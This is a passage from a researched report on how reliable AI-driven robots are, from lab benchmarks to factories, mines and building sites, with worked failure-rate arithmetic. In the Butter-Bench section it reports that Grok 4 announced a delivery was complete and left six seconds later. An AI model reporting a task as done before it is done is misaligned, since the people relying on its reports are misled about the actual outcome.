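The drop from 17 to 12 could be chance, and the next two best models did no worse with new colours and shapes than with familiar ones. Every model failed the counting tasks. When asked to shake a pepper pot twice, the robots kept shaking it and never put it down, because they could not keep track of what they had already done. Huang and colleagues did not test π0.7, which has a few seconds of visual memory that might help.

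These scores are far below the 90 per cent or more that Physical Intelligence often reports for π0.7 on familiar tasks, but Huang and colleagues used an older model, a very cheap arm and little training data. Their result is a better guide to what an ordinary laboratory can get from a downloadable model than to the best that robots can do. It is also unusually easy to check. A person with no experience of the test built a copy of the setup at another site and repeated the tasks on which the models had done best. In familiar conditions, average success was 48 per cent there and 49 per cent at the original site. In changed conditions, it was 50 and 55 per cent respectively.

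### Harder tests in simulation

Researchers also use simulation for tests that would take too long on real robots. They can run many more attempts at each task, so luck affects the results less. However, Huang and colleagues warn that simulated tests often make models look better than they are.

*Evo-DexBench* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer with simulated five-fingered hands. Its 30 tasks fall into six families that share a basic action, such as pressing a button or turning a knob. Each model got 50 demonstrations of four tasks in a family and eight of the fifth. For instance, a model might practise pressing the buttons on a desk lamp and a phone, then have to switch on a monitor.

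π0.5 again had the best overall score, but it succeeded in only 24.4 per cent of attempts. On the tasks with eight demonstrations, no model averaged more than 15 per cent. Practice on related tasks did help: it raised π0.5's success on a dishwasher knob from 36 to 46 per cent. Across all six families, though, the average gain was only 4.2 percentage points. Joining two parts, which is basic to building any machine, went especially badly. No model succeeded in more than about 5 per cent of attempts at the assembly tasks, even those with 50 demonstrations.

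Long jobs are also difficult for robots. *Behavior-Skill* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied 50 simulated household tasks from the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark. It notes that recent VLAs typically score over 80 per cent on benchmarks with short tasks, while the best reported score on BEHAVIOR-1K was 31.4 per cent. Its recordings of people doing these tasks by remote control contain an average of 23 or 24 steps, each lasting about 17 seconds.

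Errors add up quickly over that many steps. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the job, it finishes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 23.5, it finishes about 30 per cent of jobs. To finish nine jobs out of ten, it would need to succeed at about 99.6 per cent of steps. Robots can sometimes notice a mistake and try again, so this calculation is too pessimistic for a robot that recovers well.

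To find which steps cause the failures, Ma and colleagues restored the simulation to the moment before each step and tested that step by itself. In an ordinary test, a robot that drops a bag of popcorn never reaches the microwave, so nobody learns whether it could have used one. Failures were concentrated in a few kinds of step, mainly those that involve a lot of contact. Contact also makes manipulation harder than navigation for real robots, so better planning alone would not get a robot through these chores.

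### Language models in charge of robots

Several companies already use a language model to plan what a robot should do next. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested this planning separately, using a real robot with wheels, a camera and a map but no arms, so that poor manipulation could not affect the result. A language model had to direct the robot to find a package containing butter, take it to someone, wait for them to pick it up, and then return to the charger.

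The researchers split this job into five smaller tests, added the full delivery as a sixth, and ran each test five times per model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 40 per cent. Three people who did not know the building averaged 95 per cent when they steered the robot with the same tools.

In one test, the recipient had moved from the place marked on the map. The models were supposed to notice and ask where the person had gone, but none ever did. In another, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and drove off six seconds later. A version of Gemini that Google had tuned for robots scored 27 per cent, which Sharrock and colleagues take as a sign that the tuning did not help. But the difference was only four runs in 30. All the models date from 2025 and have since had successors.

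AI models have become much faster at writing robot software. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), two teams made up of eight company researchers, none of them robotics experts, tried to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. Only one team could use Claude, Anthropic's own model. In the project's second phase (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 did the programming alone. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, Opus 4.7 took less than 10 minutes in total, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it.

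But the robot dog still did not fetch the ball. Opus 4.7's program positioned the dog behind the ball but controlled its pushes too clumsily to bring the ball back. The human teams' programs had also failed at this, although people steering the dog by hand succeeded after some practice. They could see the ball drifting off course and adjust the next push. A more experienced researcher later wrote a program that worked, so the dog's hardware was capable of the task.

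*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of moment-to-moment control in more detail, mostly in simulation. When language models commanded an arm directly in a simulated kitchen, the best model completed 5.5 per cent of tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, even though the simulation paused while the model worked out each command. Keeping a legged robot upright in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but current models need several seconds to produce one.

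Much of the difficulty was locating objects. In one version of the test, the models could move a pointer over the camera image to read the distance to an object. This raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on a set of ten tasks from 6 to 32 per cent.

The researchers also let models steer a real robot dog whose own software handled the walking. Some models could reach a marked table about 8 metres away, but none could complete a loop of the office corridors using the camera. They missed turnings, or turned twice and went back the way they had come. Opus 4.6 judged that a rubbish bin was safely to one side, then walked the dog into it, and the dog dragged the bin for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the dog towards the table's reflection in a glass door.

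A language model that supervises a vision-language-action model (VLA) needs to intervene at the right times. On tasks the VLA could already do, Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it overruled the VLA too often. On three tasks the VLA could not do alone, Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed in a significant share of attempts. Berman and colleagues reasonably conclude that testing a language model alone will understate what it can do with a competent controller.

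### Which ratings are out of date?

The laundry rating is the most likely to have changed. In February, Rivière and Denain kept it at "validated in the lab" because no robot was folding the full range of ordinary clothes commercially. Two weeks later, Physical Intelligence claimed that its robot at a cleaner's worked autonomously 92 per cent of the time and needed people for the rest (RoboHorizon, *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials*, 2026). If the robot handled customers' everyday clothes and not just uniform items such as towels, laundry has reached pilot deployment.

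The finding that developers rarely demonstrate transfer is also dated, since π0.7 has folded shirts with unfamiliar robot arms. But transfer remains a limit, because Physical Intelligence's success rates of 60 to 80 per cent on new tasks are too low for most unsupervised work.

Small-object insertion is harder to judge. Google DeepMind's July model succeeded in about 90 per cent of precise insertions, far above the Robot Olympics average. But the tasks were different, and Rivière and Denain's definition requires objects that the robot has not trained on. A higher rating would be justified only if the model had a similar success rate with unfamiliar keys and plugs, at a useful speed.

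The ratings for cooking and furniture assembly probably still stand. π0.7 can make espresso and load an air fryer, but these tasks, like Zippy's work at the griddle, are only parts of cooking, still far from preparing a whole meal and learning new recipes from a few examples.

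## How reliable are robots in paid work?

A success rate of 90 per cent would be excellent in most laboratory tests, but in a factory it can mean a stoppage every quarter of an hour. In early 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi tested humanoid robots in its electric-car plant, where they took nuts from an automatic feeder and placed them in a tightening fixture (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). Over three hours, they installed the nuts on both sides at once in 90.2 per cent of attempts and kept to the line's 76-second cycle (ChinaEVHome, *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot*, 2026).

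### From a success rate to failures per hour

A 76-second cycle gives about 47 cycles an hour. A robot that succeeds with probability *p* in each cycle therefore fails about 47 × (1 − *p*) times an hour. The last column of the table shows how many robots one person could look after if each failure took two minutes to fix. This is an upper limit because it doesn't account for simultaneous failures or time spent walking between robots.

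| Success rate | Failures per hour | Time between failures | Robots per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.2% | 4.6 | 13 minutes | 6 |
| 98% | 0.95 | 1 hour | 31 |
| 99% | 0.47 | 2 hours | 63 |
| 99.9% | 0.047 | 21 hours | 630 |

Raising reliability from 99 to 99.9 per cent removes nine-tenths of the human work that each robot still needs.

TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reported that by July Xiaomi had raised its success rate to 98 per cent, one percentage point below that of its human workers. Two newer jobs, sorting flexible side panels and folding parts bins, had reached 90 per cent. Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* notes that the company gave no cycle time, uptime or number of parts with the new figure. The robot may have become more reliable partly by slowing down.

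### What a failure costs

On an assembly line, one stopped station can hold up all the others. Suppose 20 robots work one after another, each completing a task every 76 seconds with a success rate of 99.9 per cent. Each robot would fail about once every 21 hours, so the line would stop about once an hour. In *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*, Zhang (2026) reports that Li Long, who runs the robotics business at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer, warns that robots there work alongside dozens of people and one malfunction can disrupt the entire line.

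Amazon designed its warehouse robot Vulcan so that many failures affect only the robot itself. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that puts goods into fabric shelving units. Each robot has a rack of 32 waiting items, and its software picks one that is likely to fit a particular gap. If the robot can't make enough room, the item goes back on the rack or to a human worker. A shelving unit that leaves without receiving anything wastes at least 12 seconds. Dropping or damaging an item is worse, and so is a jam that someone has to clear.

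A 99 per cent success rate may be too low for a car assembly line but good enough for a laundry, where a badly folded towel just needs folding again.

### The record so far

The best-known deployments differ in what their owners measured as well as in how well the robots did:

| Robot and task | Length of record | Success rate | Speed | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan, stowing goods | 500,000 items | Over 99%, by outside estimate | 92% of a person's | Amazon, its maker and user |
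| Stretch, unloading boxes | In commercial use | Over 99%, by outside estimate | Apparently faster than people | Outside reviewers |
| Dyna's robot, folding towels | 200,000 towels | 99% accepted | No figure | Its maker |
| Digit, moving plastic crates | 100,000 crates | No figure | No figure | Its maker, backed by the customer |
| Figure 02, loading sheet metal | 1,250 hours | Target of over 99% | Target of 84 seconds per cycle | Its maker; BMW confirms the hours |
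| CATL's humanoids, plugging in connectors | No figure | 99% | Human speed | CATL, their user |
| Xiaomi's humanoids, installing nuts | 3 hours | 90.2% | 76 seconds per cycle | Xiaomi, their maker and user |
| AGIBOT G2, loading tablets into testers | 64 hours | 99.99% | 18–20 seconds per operation | Its maker |

Amazon's Vulcan system stowed an average of 224 items an hour in March 2025, while people stowed 243, according to Hudson and colleagues. Amazon designed Vulcan to run for more than 20 hours a day, which would more than make up the difference. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse deployments like this one are over 99 per cent reliable, and possibly 99.9. That estimate also covers Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads heavy boxes from containers. Stretch works on its own only while unloading, and an employee has to bring it to each container.

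Dyna folded 200,000 towels in three months for ten clients of a commercial laundry. In a demonstration, its robot folded 850 napkins a day. At that rate, one robot would have needed almost eight months to fold the towels, so the company must have used several robots or made them much faster. If customers rejected 1 per cent of the towels, about 2,000 needed refolding.

**Car factories.** Figure's humanoids worked at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. They picked up sheet-metal parts and set them on a fixture for welding robots, with a tolerance of 5 millimetres. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists targets of more than 99 per cent correct placement per shift and no human interventions, but doesn't give the results. The *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker* from New Market Pitch, a firm that sells market research, nonetheless records "over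 99% accuracy" as an achievement.

BMW Group confirms the 1,250 hours and 90,000 parts but doesn't give a success rate either. With three parts per cycle, the robots completed about 30,000 cycles, or one for every 150 seconds of running time, against a target of 84 seconds. Waiting for the line, testing or faults could account for the gap, but neither company explains it. Figure has since retired that model. Torka reports in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* that the model that replaced it is starting a different job at the plant, sorting parts from mixed containers into trolleys.

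Agility Robotics' two-legged robot, Digit, has moved 100,000 crates in about a year at a warehouse that the logistics company GXO runs for the clothing brand Spanx. If the warehouse operated for 250 eight-hour days, the robots together moved an average of one crate every 72 seconds. New Market Pitch considers Digit the only humanoid with independently verified productive work for several customers. It left out Tesla's Optimus because Tesla, in its results for the last quarter of 2025, described those robots as collecting data rather than doing productive work.

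CATL is the only source for the 99 per cent success rate of its humanoid robots. Outsiders cannot convert the rate into failures per hour because they don't have the cycle time or the length of the test.

### One tablet line, many success rates

AGIBOT's robots at Longcheer's factory in Nanchang have the highest reported success rate and the most confusing record. The robots take tablet computers from a conveyor, place them in testing equipment, and then sort the good ones from the defective ones.

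In April 2026, AGIBOT (2026) announced a success rate of "over 99%" with "minimal human intervention". The Australian news agency AAP reported the figure as "over 99.9%". The Financial Daily reported more than 99.5 per cent over eight hours, while CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reported that the robots needed no human intervention. At 19 seconds per operation, a robot completes about 1,500 operations in eight hours. A success rate of 99 per cent would mean about 15 failures in that time, and 99.9 per cent would mean one or two.

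Several of these accounts also report an output of 310 tablets an hour. One robot that needs at least 18 seconds per operation can complete at most 200 operations an hour, so the higher figure must come from several robots or from handling more than one tablet at a time.

In June, AGIBOT broadcast the line live for six days. The Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* describes the run as "continuous 24/7", which would be 144 hours. The Robot Report gives about 100 cumulative hours, and AGIBOT (2026) gives just over 64. AGIBOT's figure is the most believable because Zhang reports that the robots worked from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., which comes to 66 hours over six days.

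AGIBOT counted 64,828 tasks with a 99.99 per cent success rate, which, allowing for rounding, means between three and ten failures across all the robots. In one failure, a robot lost its connection to the test equipment and two tablets ended up stacked. A person had to step in, and the robot was working again at another station about two minutes later. LeiTech has since reported AGIBOT's claim that eight robots maintained the same rate for 105 days.

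If these figures are right, learned control can be reliable enough for a production line when the objects are identical and arrive in nearly the same place. They provide little evidence about varied work. Li told Zhang that engineers still have to train the robots for every new application. The first workstation took about four months to set up, although AGIBOT says it can copy one in a week or two.

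### The people behind a success rate

A high success rate can leave out a lot of human work. At Amazon, one person feeds three stowing robots. That person takes goods out of mixed crates, checks for damage and expired dates, and sets aside items the robots can't handle, such as liquids. The success rate applies only to the items that remain. Hudson and colleagues designed the system for 80 per cent of the warehouse's items, and Amazon says Vulcan can currently handle about three-quarters of its products.

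People also change the job to suit the robot. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) follows a robot that packs bags into boxes at a Siemens factory. Human packers shake each bag to settle its contents and curl it to fit the box. The engineers dropped both steps because operators could not demonstrate them consistently by remote control. The model also struggled with repeated shaking, like the robots with the pepper pot. Training for the simplified job still required 2,535 recorded episodes. Simplifying the job was sensible engineering, but the resulting success rate does not show how well the robot would do the original one.

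People also help by watching or steering the robots. At a South Carolina factory run by the bearing maker Schaeffler, Agility's robot Digit carries 25-pound (11-kilogram) baskets of parts. It replaced one worker, who moved to inspection. New Market Pitch reports that an Agility contractor stands by to supervise it. If the contractor watches only one robot, the job still takes one person's labour. In a pilot at the car-parts company Magna, people remotely operated Sanctuary AI's robots for most of the work.

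Engineers from AGIBOT and the Longcheer factory fixed about 60 problems between the first trials and the livestream, including sensor errors that made robots collide. The success rate does not reflect this work, though later workstations can reuse some of it.

Companies also choose what to call a failure. In 2026, Figure broadcast its humanoids sorting packages for more than 24 hours, and its chief executive claimed "zero failures" in over 30,000 packages. According to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, an expert who watched saw a robot knock one package off and saw others with their barcodes facing the wrong way. A robot can make such mistakes without needing rescue, but a warehouse would still have to deal with those packages. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* reports that no independent party audited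 the run.

Minutes of human work per robot-hour would be a better measure than any of these success rates. This measure would include feeding, supervision, remote control and repairs, and a buyer could compare it directly with the labour the robot replaces. None of the companies in the table publishes it.

### Hands, touch and batteries

Robots in paid work also wear out. At BMW, the forearm was the part of Figure's robot that failed most often. It held the wrist's motors and electronics in a tight space, where they were hard to cool, and its cables flexed whenever the wrist moved. For the next model, Figure removed those moving cables and a circuit board that passed signals to the wrist. The company describes hardware failures as "minimal" but gives no number.

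Robot hands have to survive many movements. A robot that gripped one object every 76 seconds for 20 hours a day would close its hand almost 1,000 times a day. If the hand lasted 100,000 grips, it would need replacing after three and a half months, or sooner in a faster job. Vulcan holds each item between two flat paddles instead of fingers. Conveyor belts built into the paddles slide the item into place, and a thin aluminium plank pushes other goods aside.

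Vulcan also measures force. The shelves it works with have elastic bands across the front, and when a robot without a sense of touch meets a soft barrier, it tends to either make an emergency stop or smash through, according to Fortune (2025). Xiaomi uses touch to correct its robots' grip on the nuts, and Figure has put touch sensors in the hands of its newest model. Touch isn't always essential. Physical Intelligence's robots turned keys using only cameras, but they failed about half the time on household tasks like this. Companies that need a success rate of 99 per cent or more have good reason to pay for extra sensors.

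Fixed arms like Vulcan can run on mains power, while humanoids carry batteries. If a robot works for *w* hours and then charges for *c* hours, keeping one workstation running takes 1 + *c*/*w* robots. With four hours of work and two of charging, a factory would need three robots for every two stations. In April 2026, New Market Pitch found no Western humanoid deployment that ran around the clock. Most worked between 4 and 10 hours a day, with breaks for charging. The Chinese company UBTech has shown its Walker S2 changing its own battery on a production line, which would shorten the breaks, but no customer had published figures for continuous use. UBTech has acknowledged that the robot is about half as efficient as a person.

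### Robots that can fall over

An ordinary industrial arm is bolted to the floor, and its brakes lock it in place when someone presses the emergency stop. A two-legged robot needs power to balance, so cutting the power makes it fall. If the robot weighs 70 kilograms and its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, the fall releases about 600 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram sack dropped from 6 metres.

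Safety rules for fixed robot arms don't carry over easily to industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for these robots. They must be able to detect a person and move into a stable position, such as a crouch, before shutting down.

For now, companies mostly keep humanoids and people apart. New Market Pitch found that every documented humanoid in a US factory worked in a cage or a separate zone, including Digit, which works behind plexiglass at Schaeffler. It concludes that safety certification, rather than AI, is holding humanoids back. That seems too strong, since Xiaomi's robots were still failing several times an hour in March and UBTech's are slow even where they are allowed to work. But the separation removes much of the reason for giving a robot legs, because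 inside a fence a fixed arm can often do the same job without a battery or any risk of falling.

A wheeled base is a compromise. AGIBOT's G2 has a humanoid upper body on wheels and works on the same production line as people. But wheels are of little use on ladders, rubble or the stairs of an unfinished building.

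## How close are factories, mines and building sites to running without people?

A lights-out factory runs for long periods with nobody on the floor, so machines must supply the right parts and tools, plan the work and deal with jams. Even a robot that never made a mistake would be held up if any of this failed. The most convincing examples of lights-out factories are those that cut metal.

### A motor shaft's route through a factory

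Suppose a factory is going to make steel shafts for robot motors. First, an engineer decides on the order of the cuts and how to hold the metal for each one, which is known as process planning. A programmer turns the plan into instructions for a lathe. A technician fits the clamps and cutting tools, makes a trial shaft and measures it. After that, machines can do most of the work:

| Stage | What machines do | What people usually still do |
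|---|---|---|
| Material flow | A warehouse system delivers steel blanks and a robot loads them | Restock the warehouse |
| Cutting | The lathe follows its program and swaps worn tools for spares | Supply new tools and clear tangled metal shavings |
| Inspection | A probe measures the shaft and corrects the next cut | Find out why shafts keep coming out wrong |
| Fault handling | The lathe stops and sends an alarm | Find the cause, fix it and restart |
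| Changeover | The lathe loads another program | Fit and test new clamps and tools |

FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* describes much the same arrangement for the company's own motor parts, with an automated warehouse supplying the lathes and robots loading and unloading them.

How long such a line can run alone depends on its supplies as well as its robots. If a shaft takes 15 minutes, a lathe that runs from 6 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday needs 248 blanks. If one of its tools cuts for three minutes per shaft and wears out after an hour of cutting, the lathe also needs 13 of those tools. A 30-day run would need 2,880 blanks and 144 tools.

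The trade site Industrial Automation India reports that FANUC's production lines can run unattended for thirty days, though it adds that people do the preventive maintenance, programming and supervision. FANUC itself makes a more modest claim, that its machining factories can run unmanned for "long hours, including nights and weekends". In assembly, people and collaborative robots (designed to share a workspace with people) put together machine-tool spindles and the heavy parts of moulding machines.

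*Direct input and output system* argues that FANUC's unmanned factory depended as much on a material-handling system conceived by Tetsuro Mori of Seibu Electric as on its robots. Without a supply of parts to load, the robots could not keep working overnight.

Other factories have also automated making parts more fully than assembling them. At Xiaomi's new appliance complex in Wuhan, the Malaysian news agency Bernama found full automation especially in the workshops that mould plastic and stamp sheet metal. A mould or press holds the material in a known position, whereas an assembly robot has to fit together many parts that each vary slightly.

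### One phone every six seconds

Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing, which opened in 2024, is probably the best-known "dark factory". La Gaceta's *A oscuras y sin empleados* wrongly claims both that nobody works inside the factory's production area and that a phone comes off the line about every second.

*Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Huy Duc, 2026) follows a phone through production. Workers load components into machines that place them on a circuit board. Robot arms carry up to 40 boards at a time to be tested, and another robot adds cushioning and steel plates. After final assembly and more tests, workers move the phones to the packaging equipment. Schmidt, who toured the factory at the company's invitation, reports in *Factory visit at Xiaomi* that people also clean the camera lenses under a microscope. Technicians respond whenever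 the system raises an alarm.

Xiaomi's factory finishes a phone every six seconds, but making each one takes longer and involves more than 200 steps. At its full capacity of 10 million phones a year, the factory would finish one every 3.15 seconds, according to SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone*.

Xiaomi told Schmidt that a conventional line needs about 450 employees to make 300 phones an hour, while its own line needs 220 to make 600. If the company counted both workforces in the same way, automation has cut the labour in each phone by about three-quarters. With 220 employees, the line is still far from running without people.

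The company also describes production as 81 per cent automated without explaining what the percentage measures. *One Smartphone Every Six Seconds* (Chiang, 2025) reports a yield of 99 per cent, a figure given by the company's marketing director. At 600 phones an hour, that leaves six an hour that need repair or end up as scrap. The changeover time is more impressive, since a phone factory has to switch models often. Schmidt reports that Xiaomi can now convert a line to a new model in ten hours, compared with a week before.

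Before Xiaomi, the usual example was the Philips shaver factory at Drachten in the Netherlands, with 128 robot arms and, according to La Gaceta, nine people. They check quality, repair the robots and reprogram them for new shavers. The nine are probably not the factory's whole staff, since the journalist John Markoff reported "several dozen workers per shift" there in 2012.

### Why chip plants still employ thousands

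Chip plants have automated the movement of materials more than almost any other kind of factory. Silicon wafers travel in sealed pods, typically 25 to a pod, on vehicles that hang from ceiling rails. Software selects the next machine, and the vehicle lowers the pod onto it. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps over several months, and nobody has to carry it between them.

Yet the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC said in 2024 that its first three plants in Arizona would create about 6,000 direct jobs. Technicians open the machines to clean them and replace worn parts, and engineers find the causes of defects and adjust the process. Because the machines are expensive, an hour of lost production can cost much more than an hour of a technician's time. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to keep many technicians on hand, even if they need hardly anyone to move wafers.

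Suppliers of other AI hardware also expect to hire. Coherent is expanding a Texas factory that makes a material for the lasers that link AI chips, and expects the plant to create about 550 manufacturing, engineering and technical jobs, according to WSOC-TV's *Nvidia's Huang pledges AI will boost manufacturing jobs*. Zitz (2026) writes in *Automation And Robotics Will Not Solve Your Workforce Problem* that automation generally reduces the need for machine operators and increases the need for technicians.

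### When carmakers automated too much

In the 1980s, General Motors spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment, hoping to overtake its Japanese competitors. At its Detroit-Hamtramck plant, which opened in 1985, painting robots sprayed one another instead of the cars, and production stopped while technicians looked for software faults.

GM also ran a plant in Fremont, California, as a joint venture with Toyota. It relied on Toyota's way of organising work and used far less new technology. In *The Machine That Changed the World*, Womack, Jones and Roos (1990) calculated that assembling a car there took 19 hours of labour, compared with 31 at an older GM plant in Massachusetts. The Fremont cars had a third as many defects.

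Tesla later bought the Fremont plant and ran into similar trouble. It had planned to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017 on a highly automated line, but made fewer than 800 in the last seven working days of the year. One robot kept failing to pick up the fibreglass mats it was supposed to lay on battery packs. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, later said that engineers compared cars with and without the mats, found no difference in noise, and got rid of both the mats and the robot. Tesla also tore out a complicated network of conveyors. Musk called the excessive automation his own mistake and wrote that "humans are underrated". Tesla set up another assembly line in a large tent, with more manual work, and reached 5,000 cars a week in mid-2018.

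Both companies automated work before they fully understood it. If a bracket is slightly bent, a worker pushes it into place and may never mention it, but a scripted robot stops or damages the car. Engineers then have to remove a variation they didn't know existed, and a new line may have hundreds of these.

Factories now have better ways to avoid such problems. The electronics manufacturer Foxconn simulates robot workstations and the routes of driverless carts before it buys the equipment, according to the chip designer NVIDIA, which sells the simulation software. The simulation can reveal that two robots will collide, but it can't predict defects in a supplier's parts, such as bent brackets. Learned control can help robots handle these defects by adjusting their movements to what their cameras and force sensors detect. It may also reduce the cost of switching a production line to a new product.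 The Indian Express' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines* reports that SkildAI is supplying a general-purpose model for robots at Foxconn's plant in Houston, where conventional robots would need extensive engineering for each new process.

### Robots that build AI servers and robots

In October 2026, NVIDIA released results from its work with Foxconn on one of the hardest jobs in a server factory. The companies used robots to assemble test trays, which check NVIDIA's GB300 computing systems before they go to customers. The trays are made in small volumes and their design changes often, so a production line built for one design wouldn't pay for itself.

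Each tray needs a busbar, a metal bar that distributes power, which the robot has to pick up, position and screw down at 16 points. The robot also has to plug in four connectors with flexible cables attached. World Journal's *Nvidia攜鴻海攻AI 機器人幫大忙 伺服器產線自動化首曝光* reports that the companies developed special 3D-printed fingers, force sensing and software that locates tiny connectors among shiny surfaces. ServerNews' *Машины, которые делают машины* gives the results:

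| Job | Success rate | Time taken | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the busbar | Over 95% | 160 seconds | 99.5% in 124 seconds |
| Plug in the connectors | 90–95% | About 40 seconds per cable | 72 seconds for all four cables |

At 40 seconds each, the four cables take 160 seconds, more than twice the target. If the success rate applies to each connector separately, and failures are independent, the robots plug in all four without help on only 66 to 81 per cent of trays. NVIDIA says the system isn't ready for mass use, partly because the two arms are hard to coordinate. The table has no success rate for people, so we can't tell from it whether robots are better at the job, despite the improvement claimed in the headline of Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* (2026).

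World Journal also reports that Foxconn builds racks for NVIDIA's next system, Vera Rubin, on a "100% automated" line, but doesn't explain what the percentage covers. The claim is more plausible than it would be for GB300, because NVIDIA removed the cables from inside Vera Rubin's computing trays and says the trays go together up to 18 times faster. Like Tesla with its mats, NVIDIA found it easier to remove a difficult step from the design than to automate it. Even if the whole line runs by itself, it only joins parts made in other factories.

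Humanoids do very little of this work so far. Foxconn and NVIDIA originally aimed to have them working in Houston by the first quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. At the end of October, a Foxconn executive said that "more than 10" were in use at the company's Texas sites, according to Business Standard's *Foxconn working on new tie-up with OpenAI, says no AI bubble* (2026). Foxconn has six factory buildings in Houston alone. It hasn't published the robots' share of the work, but so few machines can't account for much of it.

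Robots help to make robots, but no published figure gives their share of the labour in building a complete one. FANUC reports that robots carry out every stage of assembling its servo amplifiers, the units that supply controlled power to a robot's motors, from mounting the circuit boards to testing. For finished robots, FANUC describes automatic transport and testing but does not say how much of the assembly robots do. Almond's robot Axol can do one simple step in its own production.

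### Can AI plan the work as well?

Process planning and programming happen mostly on a computer, so AI can take them over more easily than assembly. CloudNC, a British company, claims that its software can do up to 80 per cent of the programming for many milled parts. An engineer has to check the result, because one wrong movement can drive a cutting tool into a clamp.

Software can design some parts too. In 2024, the company LEAP 71 test-fired a small rocket engine that its software had designed in less than two weeks. The software relies on engineering rules that people wrote, not on a language model. People also had to finish the printed engine and set up the test.

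Running a factory also involves constant replanning, for example when a delivery is late. Foxconn says AI has cut the labour needed for its production scheduling by 25 per cent (EconoTimes, *Foxconn Reports 2.48x Faster Training on DGX SuperPOD With DGX GB200 Systems*, 2026). In 2026, NVIDIA announced a design for an AI "factory manager" that would monitor a plant's data and direct other software and machines to fix problems. The design is a template for other companies to build on, so it isn't yet evidence that AI can manage a factory.

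In a **closed-loop laboratory**, software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the result determines the next one. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the language model GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 chemical mixtures for making protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them in six rounds, and the companies said the cost of the protein fell to 40 per cent below the previous best. Staff prepared and loaded the supplies. The laboratory could test so many mixtures because every experiment had the same form, with small amounts of liquid in standard plates.

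An automated laboratory also has to interpret its results correctly. In 2023, the developers of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Outside chemists re-examined the measurements and concluded that the software had misidentified many of the products and that none was new. A factory with unreliable automatic inspection might similarly keep making faulty parts through an unstaffed weekend.

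### Driverless mines

Driverless haul trucks are the largest case of autonomous heavy work. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 5,684 autonomous and "autonomous-ready" trucks at surface mines in July 2026, 3,843 of them in China. The Chinese total was 562 in 2024 and 2,090 in 2025, according to the trade publication Mining Technology. Autonomous-ready trucks have the equipment but may still have drivers, so the number running without one is lower.

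The trucks work in unusually favourable conditions. They drive the same few routes between the digging face and the crusher or dump, on private roads where the mine controls access. A central system assigns each truck a route and keeps it away from other vehicles. When the route changes, someone has to update the digital map. According to Skillings, another trade publication, such a system also needs reliable communications, emergency-stop procedures and rules for mixing driverless and manned vehicles.

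A mine with driverless trucks can still need a large workforce, because people generally load the explosives, change the tyres and operate the excavators that fill the trucks. GlobalData counted just 426 autonomous blasthole drills in June 2026, and Mining Technology estimates that about 4.2 per cent of the trucks, drills and underground loaders in use are autonomous.

### Building sites

Construction companies have a strong reason to automate. Rivière and Denain note that the United States is short of hundreds of thousands of skilled construction workers and that the industry's productivity has barely grown in decades. But most construction robots do only one step, such as demolition, bricklaying or surveying.

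Jaibot, a robot made by the toolmaker Hilti, drills holes in ceilings at positions taken from a digital plan of the building. A worker steers it to each area, and other people then hang the pipes and cables. Automating one step at a time has a limited effect on the total labour. If bricklaying accounts for 10 per cent of the labour on a house, a robot that does 80 per cent of the bricklaying saves at most 8 per cent of the total, minus the time people spend setting it up.

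The main difficulty on a building site is the site itself, which changes as work proceeds, whereas a mine's haul road may stay in place for months. An open floor may have a wall across it the next day and plasterboard stacked in front of that wall the day after. Each trade also has to adapt to the previous trade's work. If a doorway is two centimetres too narrow, a carpenter trims the frame, while a robot that only follows the plan tries to fit a door that is too wide.

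Builders can avoid some of this by making wall panels or whole bathrooms in a factory, where robots have fixed workstations. People still have to prepare the ground, join the modules and connect the water and electricity. This on-site work also limits how far automated industry can expand without human labour, because every new factory, mine and data centre starts as a building site.

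## Can machines make copies of themselves?

Even the most automated factories depend on machines that people built elsewhere. If machines could make copies of themselves, industry could expand without a matching increase in workers. John von Neumann showed that this is logically possible, but the engineering is much harder, and nobody has yet built a machine that makes all its own parts.

### One description, two uses

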